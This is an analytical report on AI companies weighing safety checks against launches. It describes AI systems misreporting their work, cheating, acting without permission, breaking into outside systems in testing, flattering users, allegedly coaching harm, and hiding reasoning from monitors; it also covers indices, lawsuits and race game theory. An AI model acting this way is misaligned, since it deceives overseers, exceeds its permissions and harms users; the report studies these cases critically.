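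The Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm and has no threshold for either fault. OpenAI had recently added an alignment evaluation that can block a model before employees start using it, according to its *Safety overview*. But Jain compared GPT-6.1 with the previous model without giving a pass mark. The public therefore knows that GPT-6.1 failed, but not by how much, or whether a slightly better model would have passed.

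OpenAI could have made the same decision for commercial reasons. An agent that misreports its work is a bad product, and customers who lost data to it would complain. OpenAI also had other new models to offer. It had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. A shortage of processors seems an unlikely explanation, given three launches in a month.

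Still, OpenAI gave up a model that was better at the work customers pay for, and turned to making later models safer. This is the best public example of a check overriding a launch date, because the company had a finished model, a planned date and no outside order to stop.

xAI and OpenAI faced a similar fault about a year apart. Both had an agent that was less honest than the company's previous model. xAI had a written limit and launched anyway, whereas OpenAI had no published limit and cancelled. The tests were different and GPT-6.1 was far more capable, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that a written number matters less than whether somebody inside the company can stop a launch and is willing to.

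### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades whole companies twice a year. For its summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts graded each area from A to F. They were the AI researchers Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng, the governance scholar Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. The institute averaged their grades and kept individual grades confidential.

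| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

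Some of the changes in letter grades are smaller than they look. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02, and Meta reached its D+ by the same margin. If all seven experts graded all six areas with equal weight, OpenAI received 42 grades, and raising any three of them by one step would have kept it at C+. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is far too large to be explained by a few one-step differences.

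Changes in rank are a little more informative. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, which fairly describes what happened with Grok Code Fast 1. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause unilaterally. Some of the changes in rank may come from two indicators the institute added in this edition, on safety incidents and military use.

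The index measures disclosure and policy much more than harm. Ten of its indicators concern information sharing, and many others depend on what a company has written about its tests, governance or treatment of whistleblowers. Only the new indicator on safety incidents deals directly with harm that a company's products have caused or allegedly caused. A company could raise its grade by publishing a better whistleblowing policy without making its chatbot safer. The five companies that answered the survey also took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also earns credit, because it supplies evidence and is itself one of the indicators.

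Disclosure is still worth measuring because outsiders can't check a promise without it. But a company's disclosure grade is a poor guide to whether it will delay its next launch. The evidence for this edition was also collected before OpenAI's pause, the cancellation of GPT-6.1 and xAI's removal of its limit on lying. The index recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using a model internally before employees start using it widely. OpenAI had introduced such a check by September, though probably more because of the break-in than because of the index.

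### The cases that stay hidden

A company that retrains a model after a bad result usually has nothing to announce. The model comes out later, and if the company never gave a date, customers don't know it was late. Avasare mentioned that Anthropic held back a chatbot before ChatGPT existed, but few people outside the company could have noticed that delay when it happened. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that, with Astra, OpenAI may have become the first leading lab to announce that it was holding a model back over its hacking abilities. Nobody knows how many unannounced delays came before it.

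Failures are much easier to find when there is a written record. Stein-Perlman could catch xAI because the company had published both a limit and a score that exceeded it. If a company never tests for dishonesty, it has no score to compare with a limit. xAI's framework no longer has numbers, so nobody will be able to catch the company this way again, however its models behave.

The effect on the public record can be large. Let w be the share of conflicts in which the check beats the launch date. Let a be the chance that the public hears about one of those cases, and b the chance that it hears about a case in which the launch date won. Then the check will appear to have won in this share of the known cases:

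wa / (wa + (1 − w)b)

Suppose a company abides by the check in three out of four cases, but only 20% of those cases become public, compared with 60% of the others. Its publicly known cases will be split evenly between the two kinds. The split will also be even for a company that abides by the check in only one out of four cases but advertises its good decisions, so that 60% of those become public and only 20% of the others do.

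Counting public cases can't show which company is more careful or whether a company usually puts the launch date first. To determine either, an outside auditor would need every planned launch date, including those never announced, and the test results managers had when they decided.

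## Harm to chatbot users: investigations and lawsuits

Lawsuits can reveal hidden test results because courts can order companies to hand over internal documents, but most chatbot suits have not reached that stage. For now the evidence consists of a leaked rulebook, a company's account of its own mistake, the recollections of former employees, and many legal complaints, which contain unproven allegations. Juries have ruled against Meta, but over its social networks rather than its chatbots. Even so, *The Atlantic*'s charge that the old motto has returned ought to fit consumer chatbots best, since the people at risk are ordinary users, many of them children.

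### Meta's rules for chats with children

Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram, and Meta confirmed that they were genuine. The document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, according to the Reuters report in Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

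Meta had reason to be careful, because Senator Edward Markey had written to Zuckerberg about the company's chatbots on 27 September 2023, according to a later letter from Markey. Reuters published its report almost 23 months later, on 14 August 2025. Meta had removed the passages about flirting and romantic role play earlier that month, less than two weeks after Reuters asked about them.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. He said Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, such as one that let the chatbot argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta later added rules for teenagers' use of its chatbots, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*.

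It is hard to see how so many departments approved a mistake. Perhaps nobody read every example in such a long document, or perhaps the reviewers read these ones and accepted them, which would count as accepting harm. The document doesn't show how often such chats took place or how they affected children, though *The Wall Street Journal* had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. Lawyers and an ethicist had approved the long rulebook, so it doesn't appear to have been written in haste, and nothing Reuters quoted gives user growth or a launch date as the reason for the rule.

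### Grok and "user active seconds"

The evidence about xAI's motive is much stronger, although most of it comes from unnamed people. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* drew on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X, the social network xAI owns. According to Knobloch's summary of the investigation, *Media report*, xAI asked the staff who shape Grok's answers to sign a waiver in the spring of 2025 agreeing to work with obscene content. Musk was promoting a new measure of success, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok. The company released sexualised AI companions and loosened its safeguards on sexual material.

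According to another summary, by ForkLog, X's safety team repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities, and xAI had only two or three people working to prevent serious harm. Some xAI workers told Business Insider they had come across AI-generated child sexual abuse material in their work.

Around New Year 2026, users began using Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, which appeared publicly on X. The company's usage policy banned such images of minors. On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that engagement over the previous four days was the highest in the company's history. The New York Times (2026) pointed out that he did not mention the images. The record engagement coincided with the spread of the images, but Bier's post doesn't prove that they caused it.

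Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". The denial was narrow, since many complaints concerned adults or images that were not fully naked. Hours later, X's safety team announced that it was adding safeguards, according to The Verge. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told PBS that xAI seemed to be adding them gradually, in response to pressure from regulators and the public. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued, alleging that Grok kept producing explicit images of her after she complained. Roughly seven to ten months passed between the waiver and the January safeguards.

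If the former employees are right, xAI foresaw this kind of harm and went ahead to attract users. Grok had too few users to fill xAI's largest data centre, and the company took risks to find more. Unlike Anthropic's "success disasters", which came from too much demand, this failure apparently came from too little demand rather than overstretch.

### Five days with a flattering model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's own failure in unusual detail. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flattered people and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

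The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write several replies, scores each with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A hypothetical example shows how a modest change in weights can lead training to favour flattery. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user approval has 20%, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training repeatedly reinforces flattery.

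Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company's launch checks included no test for it. The automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI launched it despite the testers' concerns. The company later described this decision as "the wrong call". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's written guide to model behaviour has an entire section against sycophancy.

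The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night, three days into the release, it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began fully restoring the earlier version, and it finished about a day later, five days after the release began.

OpenAI then promised to block launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when user figures looked good. It appears to have kept this promise at least once, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra almost 17 months later over the model's honesty and its tendency to act without permission.

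### What the suits against OpenAI allege

OpenAI withdrew the update but kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026. Many people have sued over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, and some of these cases are unrelated to the five days in April. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. His parents allege that ChatGPT coached him. OpenAI has denied that its products were responsible, according to Fortune (2026).

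In a case from October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT talked her into reducing her seizure medication and hiding this from her neurologist. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day after she died, but it had already scheduled the model's retirement, as Ghosts in the Machine's *ChatGPT Coached Her Off the Pills, Suit Says* (2026) notes.

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman personally and five OpenAI entities. Its ten counts include negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and the state wants up to $10,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The total would depend on how a court counts violations. If each misled user counted as one, penalties for 100,000 users could reach $1 billion.

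Florida alleges that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was harmful and ignored safety warnings (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026). If the state can prove this, it will show that OpenAI accepted harm in order to move fast. In September, the state also asked for a temporary order that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026).

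Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were not. They also accuse it of rushing from one release to the next with too little testing, and of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. Texas filed its own suit later that month, according to International Business Times UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* (2026).

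The states suing OpenAI are copying a method that worked against Meta. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for telling the public that its social networks were safe for children, and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August 2026 Meta agreed to a settlement worth up to $18 billion with nearly every state. These cases were largely about whether Meta had told the truth about its product. Under laws against misleading the public, a reckless company that admitted its risks might fare better than a cautious one that overstated its safeguards, so a verdict against OpenAI would not necessarily show that it had moved too fast.

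OpenAI's replies vary with the case. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It says it already has parental controls, break reminders and age-specific protections, and in August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens. It also says that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to Levy (2026), *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

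That average is not very reassuring, because the worrying cases are the heavy users. If 98% of teenagers spent 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and the other 2% spent four hours, the average would be only 14.6 minutes.

### Character.AI's late age limit

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, some of them fictional. The company, which is not a frontier company, opened its service to the public in 2022. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old user, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, alleging that a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character had encouraged him to take his own life.

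Character.AI added parental controls in December 2024, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, but the Kentucky Attorney General alleges in a separate suit that it lacked them. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reported that on 29 October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, the company announced it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18. The change was due to take effect on 24 November, almost 21 months after Setzer's death. Kentucky argues that it was not a complete ban.

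Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* quotes a statement by Meetali Jain, a lawyer for families who have sued. She called the age limit a classic move from the tech industry's playbook, which is to "move fast, launch a product globally, break minds" and then change the product as little as possible. She also said in an interview that Character.AI should have had age limits from the start. This criticism is fair, because a company can guess, without data from millions of users, that some children will take a romantic chatbot seriously.

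JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle, and that the court dismissed the case in January 2026. No court decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death. A settlement can compensate a family, but it leaves internal documents private and sets no legal precedent for other companies. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expects a long period of further litigation.

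Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It owed more than $50 million, and Disney opened the bidding for its assets at $20 million, less than half of what it owed. On 4 November the bankruptcy court approved the rules for an auction, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

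People with claims against a bankrupt company usually have to share what is left with its other creditors. So a start-up that plans to repair harm later may not have the money to do it. Facebook, which was already very profitable when it went public, could more easily pay for its mistakes.

### What the FTC wants from OpenAI and Anthropic

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could get documents that private plaintiffs may wait years to see. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. The agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, and copies of marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The FTC also plans to make executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations.

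The agency enforces a law against unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. It is deceptive if a claim or omission would mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. That is why the agency wants advertisements as well as incident reports. If a company logged a danger in March and advertised the product as safe in April, the two documents together would be good evidence of deception.

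The demands are only partly about chatbots' effects on their users. They followed disclosures that unreleased models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. But the investigation was under way before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). The FTC had also opened a separate inquiry in September 2025 into how chatbots affect children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

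A subpoena is a request for evidence, not a finding of wrongdoing, so it should not count against either company. The agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has accused AI firms of frightening the public to get regulations that keep out smaller competitors.

### How far the likeness to Facebook goes

| Case | Known warning | Public exposure | Repair | Best evidence that the company foresaw the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
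| Meta's guidelines | Senator's letter, September 2023 | August 2025 | August 2025, after a journalist's questions | The rules themselves |
| Grok's images | Staff warnings, dates unknown | Around New Year 2026 | January 2026 onwards | Former employees and some documents |
| GPT-4o update | Testers' unease, before 24 April 2025 | Within days | 27 to 29 April 2025 | OpenAI's post-mortem, which describes a vague warning |
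| Character.AI | Not established | First suit, October 2024 | Parental controls, December 2024 (disputed); limits for under-18s, November 2025 | Plaintiffs' allegations |

The GPT-4o update is the closest match to how early Facebook worked. OpenAI tried a change on a few users, released it because those users liked it, saw that it was failing, and restored the old version within days. But restoring it would not have undone the harm to any user who had stopped taking medicine on the model's advice.

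Grok fits the critics' broader sense of the motto. If the Post's sources are right, xAI loosened its safeguards despite a warning, expecting users to like what it had been warned about. In 2025, xAI also broke its own limit on lying, so this was not the only time it prioritized a launch over a check. Meta's guidelines fit neither sense well. The company had time to write and review them, and it failed through poor judgement or inattention.

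Growth is a documented motive only for xAI, and the evidence comes mostly from former employees. OpenAI relied on user approval, which is close to a growth measure but differs because a company may sincerely think that replies people like are better replies. The claim that Character.AI sacrificed children's safety for engagement remains an allegation.

The most consistent pattern is that companies fixed problems after they became public. Meta, xAI and Character.AI all made their main changes after a journalist, a public scandal or a lawsuit drew attention to the problem. OpenAI reversed its update quickly, but it added new rules for teenagers only after the Raine family sued. In these cases, companies seem to have learned mainly from outsiders, although those that defend iterative deployment say they learn from use. Some safeguards may have prevented harm before anyone heard of it, but this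 record would not include them.

### Harm among hundreds of millions of users

Dozens of lawsuits can't show that ChatGPT raises the risk of suicide, because some of its users would die by suicide even if it had no effect. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. At the worldwide suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 people a year, a group that size would have about 45,000 suicides a year, and many of those people would have used ChatGPT in their last weeks. The lawsuits can't show that ChatGPT is safe either, because many families never see the conversations and few of those who do will sue.

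Counting deaths is also too crude a way to judge a single update. About 370 suicides would be expected among 500 million people in the three days before OpenAI's first fix. If the flattering update had raised the rate by 10%, it would have caused about 37 more deaths, only about twice the ordinary random variation of 19.

Harmful replies are much easier to count. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be 750,000 people a week among 500 million. Clinicians could judge a random sample of these conversations without knowing which version of the model produced them. If one version gave a harmful reply in 3% of 10,000 conversations and another in 2% of 10,000, the difference of 100 conversations would be more than four times what chance usually produces. OpenAI already assigns versions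 to users at random when it tests updates, so it could make this comparison before a full release. Giving the same test conversations to rival chatbots would show whether one company did worse than its competitors.

Whether management was careful is a further question, and it depends on the harm that a known safeguard would have prevented. A rough measure is

avoidable harm = (q₀ − q₁) × N × t

where q₀ is the rate of serious harm per user per day without the safeguard, q₁ is the rate with it, N is the number of daily users, and t is the number of days between a credible warning and the repair. Suppose a service has 100 million daily users and a safeguard would prevent one serious harm for every ten million of them each day. A company that takes three days to add it allows 30 avoidable harms. One that takes 13 months, the time between Garcia's suit and Character.AI's limits for minors, allows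 almost 4,000.

The companies' reply about scale is a good defence only for the harm that would occur even with the safeguard in place. Outsiders can estimate t from public records, but the companies hold the conversations needed to measure q₀ and q₁. An independent auditor with access to those conversations could make the comparison, and the FTC or a court might eventually obtain enough of them to do the same. Judging Meta's guidelines doesn't require this calculation, because its staff had approved the harmful chats in writing.

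## Why companies that call for a slower pace keep racing

Many of the people who build AI have spoken publicly about the danger of moving too fast and said they want the option of slowing down, yet their companies keep accelerating.

### What employees have said

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", reproduced in full in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes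 Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause".

The statement had 1,224 signatures after a day, and Willison later gave the number as 1,324. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. So did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, although Zuckerberg declined to join the call for pacing that September. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. He also quotes a tally by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn:

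| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn is a poor source for these totals because it shows more than twice as many people at OpenAI as the *Financial Times* reported in March. If OpenAI was on course for its planned 8,000 employees by the end of the year, it had about 6,000 in July, and about 6% of them signed. Anthropic's growth rate implies it had about 4,450 employees in July, which would raise the share of its staff who signed to 12%. With either set of numbers, Anthropic's staff were two to three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's.

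Anthropic employees who didn't sign the petition may have disagreed with it or may not have heard about it in time, so support inside the company could have been anywhere between about a tenth of the staff and all of them. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI weren't defying their employers by signing, because both companies endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of the 1,134 people on an early copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), withheld their names.

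The wording was broad enough for people with very different fears to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, called it "softpedaling". He said that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge was safe, the authorities would close it at once.

The signatories' 70 comments are more informative. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he had seen how the pace "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, thought competition was keeping every lab's work on catastrophic risks to a minimum. Both insiders say directly that speed weakens checks, but neither names a particular check or launch. Only a random, anonymous survey of staff could show how many of their colleagues agree.

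On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) went further than the petition. In *An Alien Mind*, he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until the industry has shared safety standards, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. One reason he gave was that OpenAI's main way of checking its models, reading the reasoning they write down, was becoming less reliable. The models mix more of their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can work out more without writing it down.

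He also explained why OpenAI continues. It directs its research towards AI that improves itself because he believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He gave nearly the same reason for OpenAI's decision around 2017 to seek far more computing power. He thinks the best argument for training smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against other people's AI.

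On the day the essay came out, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per researcher had reached a record in mid-August. An opinion piece on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), objected that a company that says both that it must be fastest and that everyone should slow down can act only on the first statement. The objection is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had just paused some of its training, but it describes the company's research strategy well.

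Two days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that he had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. In a post quoted by Axios, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were gambling with people's lives.

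Coxon had also signed the July petition, but resigning cost him much more. He told Curi that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as an attempt to promote the company. But he wasn't an expert on Anthropic's launch decisions, because he had spent less than nine months there, building models rather than deciding when to release them.

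Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic was trying its best. He and Coxon disagreed mainly about whether working at Anthropic reduces the risk.

### A game with two companies

A simple game with invented numbers can show why companies that fear a race might still join it. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 10 points, and each chooses to pace itself or to race. If they make the same choice, they get 5 points each. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each company that races also creates a risk, such as that of an accident that ruins the whole industry, and this risk lowers each company's score by 2 points.

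A company that races alone gets 8 − 2 = 6, while its rival gets 2 − 2 = 0. If both race, each gets 5 − 4 = 1.

| The company's choice | Its payoff if the rival paces | Its payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 5 | 0 |
| Race | 6 | 1 |
| Race, with a fine of 2 for breaking a pact that the rival keeps | 4 | 1 |

Without the fine, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns one point more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 point each, although they could have had 5 each.

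With the fine, a company that expects its rival to pace does better by pacing too, since 5 is more than 4. If the rival races, the pact is dead, nobody pays a fine, and racing is still the better choice. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable. If q is the probability that the rival will pace, a company should pace when

5q > 4q + (1 − q)

which means when q is more than one half. Each company needs some way to verify what the other is doing before it can be that confident. Verification also makes the fine work. If inspectors catch a breach with probability d, a company that races alone can expect 6 − 2d, and this is below 5 only if d is more than one half.

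Companies that play repeatedly don't need a fine, because each can punish the other by racing from then on. A company that broke the pact would gain one point once and lose four points in every later round, so cheating would benefit it only if the chance of each further round were below 20%. But the petitioners worry that automated research could speed up AI very suddenly. If that gave one company a lead that nobody could close, the threat of later punishment would do little to deter it.

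The result depends on a company gaining more from racing than it loses to the extra danger. Here, switching from pacing to racing gains it 3 points of the market and loses it 2 to the danger. If each racer instead created a danger of 4 points, a company racing alone would get 4 points, less than the 5 it gets from pacing. Against a rival that races, it would lose 2 points by pacing and 3 by racing, so it should slow down even if nobody else does. If a company acting in its own interests says it can't stop unless its rivals stop, it must therefore expect to gain more from racing than it loses through the danger to itself. The game leaves out the danger to everyone else, which may be far larger.

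Restraint is harder with more companies, because one careless rival is enough to ruin the pact. The companies in the game also start level. Huxiu's writer argues that anyone who is behind and slows down will never catch up, and sees international safety standards as a way to write America's lead into law. A company or country that is behind would want something in return for signing.

### How far the companies behave like the players

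Real companies sometimes slow down on their own. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and later shelved a finished model, and Anthropic delayed training a model by at least six weeks. The game can explain this because a short pause gives up little. If racing for a year is worth 3 points, pausing for two weeks loses about 0.1, and fixing a known fault in that time could easily save more. None of these pauses came close to the year or more that might make a company lose its place in the market.

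Anthropic's condition for a longer stop closely fits the game. In June 2026, it supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier", in several countries, agreed to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). The think tank CFR quotes Anthropic as saying that effectively slowing the technology down "would likely be a good thing".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will not slow down unilaterally, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside it. He also says that the company's central business plan is "closing the loop", and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses that phrase for a future in which AI agents can build and train models themselves.

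These are Mowshowitz's paraphrases, and companies write risk factors to cover whatever might go wrong, so a warning about losing to rivals is not a forecast. The passages of the filing quoted in news reports concern the danger more than the competition. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, "which could increase the likelihood of safety incidents". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a reference to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

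Anthropic's prospectus contains 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Facebook's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The State of AI, a little-known website, argues that such warnings mean more than those given in an interview because a company is legally liable for what it says in a prospectus. That is partly right, but liability also gives a company a reason to list every danger it can think of, because investors can hardly complain later about a risk it disclosed. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down.

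Outside shareholders have little power to make Anthropic hurry, even with a stock-market listing. According to the cover page of Anthropic's filing, one share held by the co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove most of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects, so its directors would have a good legal defence if they gave up profits for safety.

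The stronger pressure on Anthropic comes from its commitments to pay for computing. Mowshowitz puts these at roughly $800 billion, nearly twelve times the company's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. The payments presumably fall over many years, and Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, but it still needs to grow a great deal to meet them. It took on this pressure by choice when it signed the contracts.

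Investors don't seem to have minded the warnings. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its earlier range of $70 to $78 (Ingram, 2026, *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*). Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases, which treats caution as a possible drawback. It also listed damage to customers' trust among the consequences of a failure, so investors have some reason to want safeguards too.

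Customers react when a rival has a better product, though little is known about how they react to calls for a slower pace. Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower third quarter partly on customers' dislike of several Opus models and on how impressive OpenAI's Astra was. If he is right, a company that falls behind can lose sales within months. He also mentions Fable's data-retention rules and a possible seasonal dip, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown came from competition.

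The US government could change the companies' incentives with a fine or a treaty, but it is in its own race with China. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reasoned about countries as the companies reason about each other. "We can't pause," he said, "because the Chinese won't pause."

### Limits that rivals could verify

The petitioners left the design of a pacing agreement to others. An older paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, proposes that developers pause together when tests reveal dangerous abilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought labs should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities. Agreeing on the principle is evidently easier than carrying it out. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the 2026 petition, mentioned one practical obstacle, antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less.

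On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their suggested yardstick, which came from Pachocki, was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

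perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and n is the number of words. Lower perplexity is better: a model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one half lowers the perplexity to 2. Inspectors could calculate perplexity with few resources, using a text the company had never seen.

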